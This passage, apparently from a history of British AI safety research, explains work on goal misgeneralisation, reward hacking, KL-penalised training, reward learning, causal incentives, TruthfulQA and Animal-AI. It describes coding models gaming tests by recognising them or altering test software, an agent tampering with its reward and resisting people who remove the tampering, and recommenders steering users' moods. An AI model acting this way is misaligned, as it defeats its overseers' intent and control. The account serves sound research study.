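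In their most striking example, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training it could follow a partner that knew the order. The researchers then replaced the partner with one that always took a wrong order, and the agent followed it anyway. The agent did far worse than one moving at random, even though it could observe the penalties it received. Nobody had designed this agent to fail, so its failure is better evidence than a failure in a game built to produce the problem.

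Shah and colleagues also tested Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They gave it ten example conversations in which a computer asks for the values of two unknowns and then works out a sum. When they prompted it to calculate 6 + 2, it produced the question "What's 6?" The examples were all correct, but they fitted both the rule "ask for what you need" and the rule "always ask something first".

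A more worrying case was InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When asked how to steal from a grocery shop, it gave detailed advice. It may have learned to be informative even when a question was harmful, because it had seen few such questions in training. But OpenAI had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded such advice. If so, the feedback was wrong and this was not goal misgeneralisation. Shah and colleagues left open which explanation was right. They also acknowledged that they could infer little from their examples about how often the problem occurs in practice, because they had designed many of them to show it.

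Some of their proposed remedies resemble earlier British work on uncertainty. For example, a developer could keep several models that all fit the training data and ask a person to decide whenever the models disagree, much as Gal's group did with driving. However, a system that waits for every model to agree may be too cautious to use.

Better general skills would not necessarily help. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent that plans with one model of how the world works and another of what is valuable. If the agent's values are wrong, a better understanding of the world makes the agent more effective at pursuing them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses CoinRun to explain how a dangerous goal could arise even when the designers have specified the right one.

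Evidence from today's language models is still hard to interpret. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) and *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) both cite the work of Langosco and colleagues. These citations show continued interest in goal misgeneralization, but not how common it is. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) applies the term to language-model agents and warns that feedback may reward them for appearing correct instead of finishing the task. Under the 2022 definitions, that is mainly a fault in the reward. Faulty rewards and goal misgeneralization are easy to tell apart in a game with a coin, but much harder when the reward comes from human ratings and some of those are mistaken.

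The same survey found little evidence that current remedies work over long tasks. One remedy is to reward each step of a model's reasoning instead of only its final answer. The evidence for this comes mainly from mathematics, where people can check individual steps. It doesn't show that the method would catch an agent whose every step looked sensible but served the wrong objective.

### Finding the levels that expose a wrong goal

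The CoinRun experiment suggested that a few unusual levels might be enough, if designers knew which ones to include. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tried to get the training program to find those levels. Krueger was an author, and Karim Abdel Sadek worked on the project as an intern in Krueger's lab, according to the ERA Fellowship's *Our Fellows*. Other authors listed affiliations with Oxford, Cambridge, UCL and Google DeepMind.

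They called a level "distinguishing" if pursuing the proxy there could give a poor result on the true goal. Suppose the best possible result in any maze is 1 and the worst is 0, and that only 1% of training mazes have the cheese away from the corner. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. If training stops once the agent's average result is within 0.02 of the best possible, it may never correct this behavior. The agent could then fail in almost every maze if the cheese is rarely in the corner after training.

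Minimax regret, which UCL researchers had used to choose training levels, removes this loophole. The program selects levels with the highest regret, meaning those where the agent falls furthest short of the best result, so it would concentrate on mazes with the cheese elsewhere. If the agent can see the whole maze, an ideal policy has no regret in any maze. Any policy within 0.02 of that ideal has a regret of at most 0.02 in every maze, and so in any mixture of mazes it meets later. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved this in general for levels that the program can choose.

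Their experiments used two cheese mazes and a version of keys and chests. With ordinary random training, agents in two of the games pursued the wrong goal until about 10% of levels distinguished it from the intended one. In the third game, about 1% was enough, so the 2% that worked in CoinRun is not a general rule. Regret-based methods usually needed far fewer of these levels. The best one succeeded in every game at every nonzero share tested, the smallest being one level in 100,000.

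That version had an unrealistic advantage because it calculated the best possible result in each maze exactly. When the method had to estimate that result from the agent's own attempts, it did worse than random training in keys and chests, where an agent rarely gets a high score by luck. The proof also assumes that the reward is correct in unusual levels. When the original set contained no distinguishing levels, the methods failed unless the program could create them by editing other levels.

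### From Cambridge to campaigning

Krueger listed Montreal, not Cambridge, as his affiliation on this paper. He had helped to found what is now the UK's AI Security Institute in 2023, as a research director, and left Cambridge for the University of Montreal in 2024. His profile at Mila, the Quebec AI institute he joined, also lists him as a member of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (*David Scott Krueger*).

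In 2025 he founded Evitable, a non-profit that campaigns against the race to build superintelligence, and he took leave from his university post for 2026. In *AI is not inevitable*, he proposed that governments get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. While at Cambridge, he wrote in the Future of Life Institute's *David Krueger* that technical research might be important but was unlikely to be decisive. Evitable now argues in its appeal for donations that most current safety research would probably not be enough if alignment turns out to be hard.

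## When is it safe to optimise an imperfect reward?

An agent can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, as the CoinRun agents did. But most rewards are only proxies for what the designer wants. In 2022 two doctoral students, Joar Skalse at Oxford and Tomasz Korbak at Sussex, led or co-led papers that worked out mathematically what training on such a reward can do.

### Hackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. Write J₁(π) for the total true reward we expect from a policy π, and J₂(π) for the total proxy reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

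J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

An agent that switched from π′ to π would score better on the proxy and do worse at the real task. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable, and switching to a policy with a higher proxy score never lowers the true score.

The definition covers every pair of policies, however unlikely training is to move from one to the other. Skalse and colleagues made it this broad because a designer can't be sure which policies training will pass through. Agents often get stuck on mediocre policies, then improve suddenly with a big change in behaviour.

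In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each room at 1, so the true reward is [1, 1, 1]. A proxy of [1, 1, 0], which leaves out the kitchen, is safe. To score higher on it, the robot must clean at least one more of the first two rooms, and neglecting the kitchen loses at most 1, so the owner never ends up worse off. A proxy of [1, 0, 0] is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores 1 and cleaning only the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would prefer the two rooms.

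Ignoring differences in value can also be safe or unsafe. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that values each at 1 is safe, because any two rooms are worth more than any one. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy is unsafe, because it scores the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, although they are worth only 2.5.

Even the safe proxy [1, 1, 0] becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Suppose the robot tosses a coin, cleans the attic on heads and does nothing on tails. On average it earns 0.5 from each of the proxy and the true reward. If it cleaned only the kitchen, it would earn 0 from the proxy but 1 from the true reward.

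### Why almost every proxy is hackable

Skalse and colleagues proved that nearly all proxies have this problem once random policies are allowed. Their proof uses visit counts. The visit count F(s, a) is how often a policy takes action a in situation s, on average, with later visits counting for less. Each visit earns a fixed reward R(s, a), so the policy's total is a simple weighted sum:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a)

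We can therefore picture each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. Policies with equal true reward lie on a flat surface, and the surfaces for different amounts of true reward are parallel. The same is true of the proxy reward.

A policy that gives every action some probability can be adjusted slightly in any direction. The policies that earn the same true reward as this one form a surface through it, and so do the policies that earn the same proxy reward. If the two surfaces tilt differently, they cross, and the policies in one of the gaps between them have a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward, so the rewards are hackable. If the surfaces coincide, the two rewards either rise in the same direction and rank all policies identically, or rise in opposite directions and rank them in reverse order.

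So a proxy is unhackable over all such policies only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. A constant proxy is safe but gives the agent nothing to learn from. The same holds for the set of policies close to the best proxy score, and for the set that nearly always choose the same action, because both still include policies that can be adjusted in every direction.

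The result changes if the agent has only a finite list of policies, such as those that never act at random in a small environment, because there may then be no policy in the gap. Skalse and colleagues argued that a useful unhackable proxy, different from the true reward, always exists in this case. Their proof gradually turns the true reward into its opposite and stops the first time two policies that the true reward ranked differently become tied. No ranking has reversed by then, so the reward at that point is unhackable.

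*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), from Edinburgh and Stanford, corrected this theorem. If there are only two policies, the first tie makes the reward constant and therefore useless. The same happens with more policies if their visit counts all lie on one line, as with "go left", "go right" and "toss a coin to decide". The corrected theorem excludes these cases, which rarely arise in practice. It guarantees only that some safe proxy exists, so the designer's own proxy may still be unsafe.

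"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" (2022) lists only Oxford, Cambridge and Mila at the University of Montreal as affiliations, so it counts as university work. It concludes that if a designer rewards a narrow task without describing everything else people care about, the reward will be hackable with respect to those broader values. It recommends using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy before deployment.

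### What behaviour reveals about a reward

Instead of writing a reward by hand, a designer can have a program learn one by watching people act or asking which of two outcomes they prefer. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what such a program could not determine about the reward even with unlimited data. Their co-authors included Alessandro Abate, who had worked on temporal-logic rewards at Oxford, and Adam Gleave, who had assessed Krueger's grant application. Skalse listed both the Future of Humanity Institute and Oxford's computer science department as affiliations, so the paper is joint work between the two.

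Watching an agent can't reveal a change called potential shaping, which an American group had described in 1999. For any function Φ of the agent's situation, it replaces the reward R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next situation and γ the discount. Suppose γ is 0.9, and Φ is 10 at a doorway and 0 elsewhere. The new reward pays a robot 9 extra for entering the doorway and charges it 10 for leaving on the next move. Discounted by one step, the charge is worth 9, so it cancels the bonus. No route becomes better or worse, and the robot has no reason to behave differently.

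Behaviour also can't show how a reward is divided among the possible outcomes of one action. Suppose a robot slips half the time when it steps forward. One reward gives 4 whether or not it slips, and another gives 8 if it slips and 0 if it stays upright. Both average 4 per step, so they lead to the same behaviour.

Some data are more informative than others. A perfect expert reveals which actions are best, but not by how much. An expert who makes more mistakes when the options are close reveals more, because the frequency of mistakes depends on the size of the gap. Comparisons work similarly. A standard model gives the probability that a person prefers path 2, with total reward G₂, to path 1, with total reward G₁, as

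exp(βG₂) / (exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂))

With β = 1, someone who prefers path 2 in 73% of comparisons values it 1 point higher, and someone who prefers it in 88% values it 2 points higher. Someone who never made mistakes would choose path 2 every time in both cases, so their choices wouldn't show how much more they valued it. Skalse and colleagues proved that unlimited noisy comparisons between stretches of behaviour of any length would determine the whole reward, except for events that can't happen. But this requires people's mistakes to follow the formula exactly, which is unlikely.

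Most of this ambiguity is harmless if the agent stays in the same environment and only needs the best policy, but it can be serious if the environment changes. If the floor freezes and the robot slips 90% of the time, the reward that gives 8 for slipping now averages 7.2 per step, while the other still averages 4. Skalse and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, a reward learned from demonstrations could have any average value wherever the odds of different outcomes have changed. This applies only to rewards that depend on the outcome as well as the action. The researchers suggested collecting data in several environments to reduce the ambiguity.

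### A Bayesian reading of training on human feedback

Developers often use human feedback to train language models in two steps. They first train a reward model to predict which of two texts a person would prefer. They then adjust the language model to earn a high reward r(x) for its texts x, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If π₀ is the original model and π the new one, training tries to maximise

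E[r(x)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

where E[r(x)] is the average reward of the new model's texts, and the KL divergence is the measure of difference that Gal and Ghahramani used in their argument about dropout. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explained why the penalty is there. They listed only the University of Sussex and New York University, so this is a university paper.

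Without the penalty, the best policy is to produce the highest-scoring text every time. This would be bad even if the reward were perfect, because a model that found the best possible poem would write nothing else. Researchers had already seen models become repetitive and less fluent in tasks such as translation, summarisation and dialogue.

With the penalty, the best policy is

π\*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

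where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, substitute this formula into the training objective, which becomes

β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals π\*.

Suppose a model gives one of two replies, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the reward model scores them 0 and 1. With β = 1, the first reply keeps its weight of 0.9 and the second gets 0.1 × e, or about 0.27. Dividing each weight by their sum gives the second reply a probability of about 0.23. With β = 0.1, the second reply's weight is 0.1 × e¹⁰, or about 2,200, and its probability is over 0.99.

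This is Bayes' rule. The original model is the prior, the reward is the evidence, and the trained model approximates the posterior. With a smaller β, the same reward counts as stronger evidence. Korbak and colleagues acknowledged that the result belongs to an older framework called control as inference, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), which applies it to language-model agents, also describes it as already known. Korbak and colleagues added an argument that people should think about language models this way. This view separates the choice of a target from the method of reaching it. For example, a developer could approach the same target by generating several texts and filtering out the bad ones, without changing the model's weights.

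The Bayesian view doesn't make the evidence correct. If the second reply is polite but false, and the reward model scored it highly for its politeness, then training with β = 0.1 makes the model almost always give the false answer. Even with β = 1, the false answer becomes more than twice as common. Korbak and colleagues accepted that a reward model is always a proxy, and noted that in two earlier studies the people comparing texts agreed with one another only 68% and 72% of the time. Their theory also gave little guidance on choosing β.

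The penalty may also matter less in practice than the theory suggests. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) discusses evidence that, for a given distance from the original model, training with an explicit penalty yields more proxy reward but no more true reward than training without one. Stopping training early may therefore work about as well as adding a penalty.

### Is the definition of hackability too strict?

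A proxy can be hackable and still harmless. Suppose the cleaning robot's owner values every room at 1, but the proxy assigns 1.01 to the kitchen. Cleaning only the kitchen 99.5% of the time then scores higher on the proxy than cleaning only the attic every time, but is worth slightly less to the owner. This makes the proxy hackable, but the difference to the owner is just 0.005, and a robot that maximises the proxy still cleans all three rooms.

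Skalse and colleagues called their own definition "strict, arguably too strict". Their main concern was that it counts a proxy and a true reward as hackable even when they disagree because of a policy that does badly on the proxy and very well on the true reward. Training on the proxy would probably never find such a policy. For example, an agent is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. They also stressed that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. They suggested ignoring small disagreements or weighting each one by how likely training is to encounter it.

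*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes a related criticism, pointing out that we can't tell from hackability alone whether the trained policy will be beneficial, harmful or catastrophic.

Skalse and others at Oxford soon measured how often harm occurs, in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023). They generated pairs of rewards in small simulated environments, treated one as the true reward, and optimised the other with increasing pressure. Nearly all the pairs must have been hackable under the 2022 definition, but the true reward rose and then fell in only 19.3% of about 30,000 cases. That share depends on how they generated the rewards, so it isn't an estimate for real systems, but it shows that hackability can be much more common than actual harm. They also developed a rule for stopping training before the true reward starts to fall.

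Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan at Berkeley called the condition for unhackability "clearly too restrictive" in *Correlated Proxies* (2024) and proposed a replacement. They start from a base policy, such as typical human driving. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward in the situations the base policy encounters. Hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the base policy achieves. In one simulation, average speed was a good proxy for short journey times under normal driving. But self-driving cars trained to maximise average speed blocked the slip road, so motorway traffic sped up while cars trying to join waited indefinitely.

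This definition led to a guarantee. Let r be the correlation, and let χ² measure how far the new policy's situations and actions differ from the base policy's. If the proxy reward improves by g, the true reward improves by at least

(g − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r

with each reward measured in its own standard deviations under the base policy. If r = 0.8, g = 1 and χ² = 1, the true reward must improve by at least 0.5. If the same gain on the proxy requires χ² = 4, the bound is below zero and guarantees no improvement. The difficulty is that nobody can calculate r exactly without knowing the true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same idea by training against a whole set of sufficiently correlated proxies.

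*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies the suggestion of ignoring small disagreements to agents that plan with an imperfect model of their environment. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model's predicted probabilities are off by at most δ, no disagreement larger than ε can arise when the agent plans fewer than √(ε/δ) steps ahead. With δ = 0.001 and ε = 0.1, the limit is 10 steps. For the same δ, planning ten times as far ahead with this guarantee would require an ε a hundred times as large.

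The strict definition is still useful for a short enough list of policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) corrects a faulty reward by asking people whether they prefer the behaviour of a policy derived from the current reward or that of a trusted reference policy. The paper proves that once the learned policy stops changing, the repaired reward and the true reward are unhackable for those two policies, so the new policy is at least as good as the reference. Developers would want to know this, though the proof assumes error-free preferences of a particular kind.

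### Reward hacking in language models

The proxies used to train language models include human ratings, ratings by other models and automatic checks, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). A coding model rewarded for passing a set of tests could exploit that reward by writing a program that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers, or by altering the software that runs them. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates flaws in the reward from gaps in the environment that let an agent avoid the task. Fixing the first usually requires a better reward and fixing the second a more secure environment, though the distinction between them is not sharp.

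The 2022 theorem gives a reason to expect such loopholes in any imperfect test, but only experiments can show how often a model will use them. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a benchmark on which the language model DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases, compared with 13.9% for R1-Zero, a version with further reinforcement learning. This is consistent with the idea that models exploit loopholes more often after more optimisation, but it is one comparison within one family of models, and *EvalSafetyGap* warns against drawing general conclusions from such rates.

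The strict definition can also miss behaviour that a developer would call hacking. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) looks for moments in training when the proxy score rises while independently measured performance falls. It notes that an exploit may also be present from the start, or may raise the score without changing the quality of the work. In the second case the true reward doesn't fall, so the exploit alone wouldn't make the rewards hackable.

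Skalse and colleagues concluded that developers who optimise a reward must limit either the policies available to the model or the amount of optimisation. The KL penalty limits the amount of optimisation. Laidlaw and colleagues tested it on a language model, using a larger reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. The original model scored 16.37. It scored 9.16 after training without a penalty, 16.81 with the KL penalty and 16.94 with a χ² penalty. The larger reward model could also be hacked with enough optimisation, so these scores are an imperfect measure of quality.

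For some methods that apply a reward while the model is answering, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that the true reward changes direction at most once as optimisation increases. If the true reward rises and then falls, there is a single best point to stop. The proxy score keeps rising past that point, so a developer needs another measure of quality to find where to stop.

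The usual KL penalty may be less reliable for agents that take many steps. It compares individual choices by the new policy and the base policy, and small differences can add up. In a simulation of insulin treatment, Laidlaw and colleagues found that a policy could give slightly smaller doses than the base policy and still leave the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. With the best penalty on individual choices, the true reward was no better than the base policy's. Penalising differences in the situations the policy reached, as well as its actions, reduced the shortfall by about a third. The two approaches are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single reply, but Laidlaw and colleagues expected them to differ as developers trained language models for long conversations and tool use.

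## What did existential-risk centres and machine learning departments produce together?

The Future of Humanity Institute belonged to Oxford's philosophy faculty, so a student there who wanted to train in machine learning needed a supervisor elsewhere in the university. For example, Michael Osborne, a specialist in Bayesian methods in the engineering department, advised Michael Cohen, a doctoral scholar at the institute. The Long-Term Future Fund supported another of Osborne's students, and Adam Gleave of the fund expected that student to benefit from discussions with Cohen.

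At Cambridge, existential-risk research and machine learning were linked mostly through people who already had university posts. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, by Chan, Salganik and colleagues, includes among its co-authors Adrian Weller, several Cambridge students and David Krueger, an affiliate of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The centre lists the paper among its resources. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence had wider ties, with staff at Imperial as well as Cambridge.

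### Why behaviour can't reveal an irrational person's values

Skalse's results on learning a reward from behaviour assumed a known link between what people want and what they do. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) studied the case where we don't know how rational someone is. They modelled a person as a reward R, which represents what the person values, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R).

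Suppose Anna chooses cake over salad every day. At least four explanations fit.

| How Anna chooses | Value of cake to her | Value of salad to her |
|---|---|---|
| Picks what she values most | 1 | 0 |
| Picks what she values least | −1 | 0 |
| Picks cake whatever she values | 0 | 0 |
| Gives in to temptation | 0 | 1 |

Her friends might favour the last explanation, but watching more of her lunches won't show whether they are right. The ambiguity remained even though Armstrong and Mindermann assumed that the observer knew exactly what the person would do in every situation.

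A scientist would normally prefer the simplest explanation, which the paper defines as the one that the shortest computer program can produce. Any explanation must reproduce all of Anna's behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. The first three explanations need only a few extra instructions, such as "give 1 to whatever Anna would do and 0 to everything else, then pick the highest", so they are close to the simplest possible. The fourth also has to specify when Anna is tempted and how strongly. Real biases involve many such details. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine.

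Reversing both the planner and the reward also adds very little to a program's length, so simplicity can't distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann proved this part of the argument, assuming a reasonable programming language. They conjectured that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the silly ones, and gave informal arguments for it.

People nevertheless judge each other's wishes fairly consistently, so they must share some assumptions beyond a preference for simple explanations. A machine would need such assumptions too. When developers train a model on human comparisons, they already assume that people usually prefer the answer they pick. Under the theorem, this kind of training may still work, but more behavioural data can't by itself show whether that assumption is right.

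No British machine learning department took part. Stuart Armstrong worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, and Sören Mindermann listed Toronto as his affiliation but did the work at the institute.

### Would an agent tamper with its reward?

Even a correctly specified reward has to reach the agent through some physical process. Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Osborne argued in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that a sufficiently capable agent would probably interfere with that process. In their example, a box displays a number for how well the world is going, a camera reads the number, and the agent receives it as reward. Everything the agent has seen is consistent with reward depending on either the number on the box or the number the camera sees. The agent can easily test which is right by putting a paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If it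 then receives a reward of 1, it has a reason to keep the paper there and to stop anyone from removing it.

The argument holds only if the agent plans ahead to get as much reward as possible and is at least as good as people at thinking of hypotheses. The agent must also start without a strong bias towards the box hypothesis and lose little by running the experiment. The paper's most alarming conclusion, that such an agent could be catastrophic for humanity, also requires that the agent be able to defeat people who try to stop it.

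Critics mainly object to the assumption that the agent pursues reward at all. Reward changes a network's weights during training, but the trained network need not pursue it, as the CoinRun agents showed. The argument is more convincing for a program that explicitly searches for the plan with the highest future reward. Cohen and his co-authors also discussed designs to which the argument might not apply, such as agents that imitate people or plan only a short way ahead.

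### A test for incentives

Researchers at DeepMind and Oxford developed a way to look for such motives in a diagram of the agent's situation. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. A diagram shows the agent's decision D, the utility U that the agent tries to maximise, and other variables X. An arrow from a variable to D means that the agent can observe that variable before it acts.

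Their main example is a program that recommends posts and earns a reward for clicks. Suppose a calm post gets 3 clicks and an angry one gets 2. The angry post also leaves the user angry, and an angry user clicks 4 more times that day, while a calm user clicks once more. The program therefore shows the angry post, which brings 6 clicks in total, compared with 4 for the calm one.

To see whether the agent benefits from changing the user, we keep the angry post but imagine the user in the mood the calm post would have produced. The total drops from 6 to 3, so the agent benefits from the change in mood. Everitt and colleagues called this an instrumental control incentive, meaning that under every optimal policy, the agent's choice affects its expected utility through its influence on a variable, here the user's mood.

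They proved that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when it contains a path of arrows

D → … → X → … → U

If no path of arrows leads from the agent's decision D to a variable X, the agent can't affect X. If none leads from X to the agent's utility U, changing X doesn't affect its utility. In either case, the agent has no incentive to change X. When a diagram does have a path from D through X to U, some choice of numbers will create the incentive, but others may not.

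In this example, the path runs from posts to opinions to clicks. The paper suggests removing this path by rewarding the program for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. The angry post would then score 3 and the calm post 4, so the program would choose the calm one. It could still change people's opinions by accident, because the definition leaves out side effects.

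The same approach applies to fairness. A university's grade predictor might not take an applicant's race as an input but still respond to it through the applicant's school, if race affects which school people attend and the school affects their grades. Removing the school from the inputs removes the incentive to respond to race.

The method requires no numbers, which is useful early in a design, but it can't show which of two incentives is stronger. Designers must also know what causes what, which is easy for parts they built themselves and much harder for a user's opinions. The paper's results cover a single decision, though that decision can be the choice of a whole policy.

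Four of the five authors listed DeepMind as an affiliation, and the fifth, Ryan Carey, listed only Oxford. The Leverhulme Centre helped fund the work. Lewis Hammond, James Fox and others at Oxford then extended the diagrams to several agents in *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2021), with support from Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council. The researchers released PyCID, software that can calculate incentives for one agent. It can also analyse games between several agents, as *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) describes.

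### TruthfulQA

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), the best-known benchmark to come from this circle, tested language models on popular misconceptions. The paper distinguished two reasons for false answers. When GPT-3 gave 14812 as the product of 1241 and 123, it had failed to learn multiplication, and a better model would make fewer such mistakes. A model trained to predict human text may also repeat a falsehood because people often write it. Lin, Hilton and Evans called this an imitative falsehood and expected it to become more common as models got better at prediction.

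Lin and colleagues wrote questions that some people would answer wrongly, tried them on the largest GPT-3 model, and discarded those it consistently got right, which left 437. They used this experience to write 380 more, which they didn't test on the model, making 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. An answer counted as truthful if it stated nothing false, so "No comment" passed. They therefore also recorded whether answers were informative. The table gives percentages.

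| Who answered | Truthful | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 350 million parameters | 37.0 | 14.2 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 20.4 | 18.2 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion, with a prompt encouraging truth | 58.1 | 21.4 |
| GPT-Neo, 125 million | 43.6 | 10.3 |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 26.8 | 18.2 |
| A person with internet access | 94 | 87 |

The larger models were less truthful, partly because small models often avoided falsehood by giving irrelevant answers. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model answered that you would have seven years of bad luck, while the smallest answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light. However, the share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose with model size. The human score came from one person, who answered 250 of the questions.

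Lin and colleagues chose questions that GPT-3 got wrong, which could have made the largest GPT-3 model look unfairly bad. But GPT-Neo and GPT-J, which they did not use to choose the questions, also did worse as they got larger. When Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones. This suggests that the misconceptions caused the decline, rather than the style of the questions.

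Truthfulness did not keep declining with size. By 2022, outside researchers had tested newer models from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI, and the largest were more truthful than somewhat smaller ones. The best was WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could search the web, though it was still far less truthful than the human baseline. Lin and colleagues had predicted that further training and access to information would help more than size alone.

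Developers continued to use TruthfulQA, and OpenAI reported results on it for GPT-4 in 2023. However, it is now a poor test of new models. Its questions and reference answers have been public since 2021, so a model may have learned them in training. In 2025 Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed that simple rules could pick the right option in about 80% of the original multiple-choice questions without using the question text. Owain Evans and others then released a version with only two options per question. TruthfulQA is now more useful as evidence that models can learn people's mistakes by imitating people than as a ranking of the best models.

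The paper lists only Oxford and OpenAI as affiliations. Evans worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and OpenAI provided access to GPT-3, so this was a partnership between a centre and a company.

### Animal-AI

Animal-AI depended much more on university departments. Computer scientists at Imperial worked with a psychologist and a philosopher of science at Cambridge, and with José Hernández-Orallo, who studies AI evaluation in Valencia. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) explained that psychologists had spent a century designing experiments that isolate one ability at a time, while AI researchers usually tested agents on games much like those used in training.

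The team built a simulated arena containing walls, ramps, boxes and food. An agent sees the arena through a camera, moves forwards or backwards, turns, and earns a reward for reaching food. *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* (Crosby, Beyret and colleagues, 2020) describes 300 tasks with three variations each. Sixty competing teams spent four months training agents without seeing the tests. The table gives the percentage of tests passed in six of the 12 categories. The best scores in different categories may come from different teams. The baseline is a simple hand-written program that heads for any food it can see.

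| Task | Baseline | Best entry |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two rewards in a Y-shaped maze | 72.5 | 88.4 |
| Going around a barrier | 0.0 | 31.1 |
| Searching a maze with several arms | 7.4 | 51.9 |
| Finding food supported by other objects or falling | 40.7 | 44.4 |
| Finding food that has moved out of sight | 0.0 | 25.6 |
| Using objects as tools | 0.8 | 9.5 |

Chicks a few days old can keep track of an object that disappears, but the best agent passed only about a quarter of the tests of this ability. The entries that beat the baseline overall averaged 30.6% on tests where other objects supported the food, which was worse than the baseline. Crosby and colleagues found that many agents ignored food in the top half of their view, probably because they had trained mostly with food on the ground. According to *Articulated Animal AI* (2024), even the best agents did much worse than a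 child in most categories.

These are clear examples of failure under distribution shift, so Animal-AI belongs in an account of safety research. However, its creators mainly wanted to encourage progress towards agents with common sense and general intelligence. A benchmark built for that purpose may help developers find weaknesses, but it may also help them build more capable agents whose goals are no safer.

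Animal-AI also shows that classifying papers by affiliation is crude. The same six people wrote the 2019 and 2020 papers, but only the first counts as joint work, because it lists their universities and the Leverhulme Centre separately. The 2020 paper lists only the centre's branches at those universities, so it counts as a centre paper.

### Who supplied what?

The existential-risk centres supplied most of the research problems, such as whether an advanced agent would seize control of its own reward, a question few machine learning departments would have given a student. The departments contributed supervisors, technical methods and academic standing, and DeepMind and OpenAI contributed researchers and models. One Leverhulme grant funded both Animal-AI and the first work on causal incentives. The Leverhulme Trust, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California and a private programme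 funded Armstrong and Mindermann.

Animal-AI would probably not have existed without its centre, because no single department had a reason to pay for a project that combined psychology, philosophy and programming at three universities. The causal diagrams would probably have been developed anyway, since DeepMind employed most of the original authors and public money later supported the Oxford students. TruthfulQA is harder to judge. Tests of factual knowledge were already common, so somebody would probably have tested misconceptions eventually, but its authors' concern with deceptive AI led them to look for errors that might get worse as models grew. Armstrong and Mindermann's basic point is easy to prove once someone asks the question, and the institute employed people to ask it.

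Oxford lost its main base for this kind of joint work when the Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024, but the research continued. Evans now leads Truthful AI, a research group in Berkeley. Cohen has since published with Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) cites Cohen's 2022 paper with Osborne. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses causal influence diagrams to formalise the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.

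Cambridge also collaborated independently of the Oxford institute. Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2023), including authors from Cambridge's psychology department and the Leverhulme Centre, released a new version of the arena in *The Animal-AI Environment*. Researchers have since used it to compare people with reinforcement learning agents and with language models that can process images.

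## How much of the work mattered for the most capable models?

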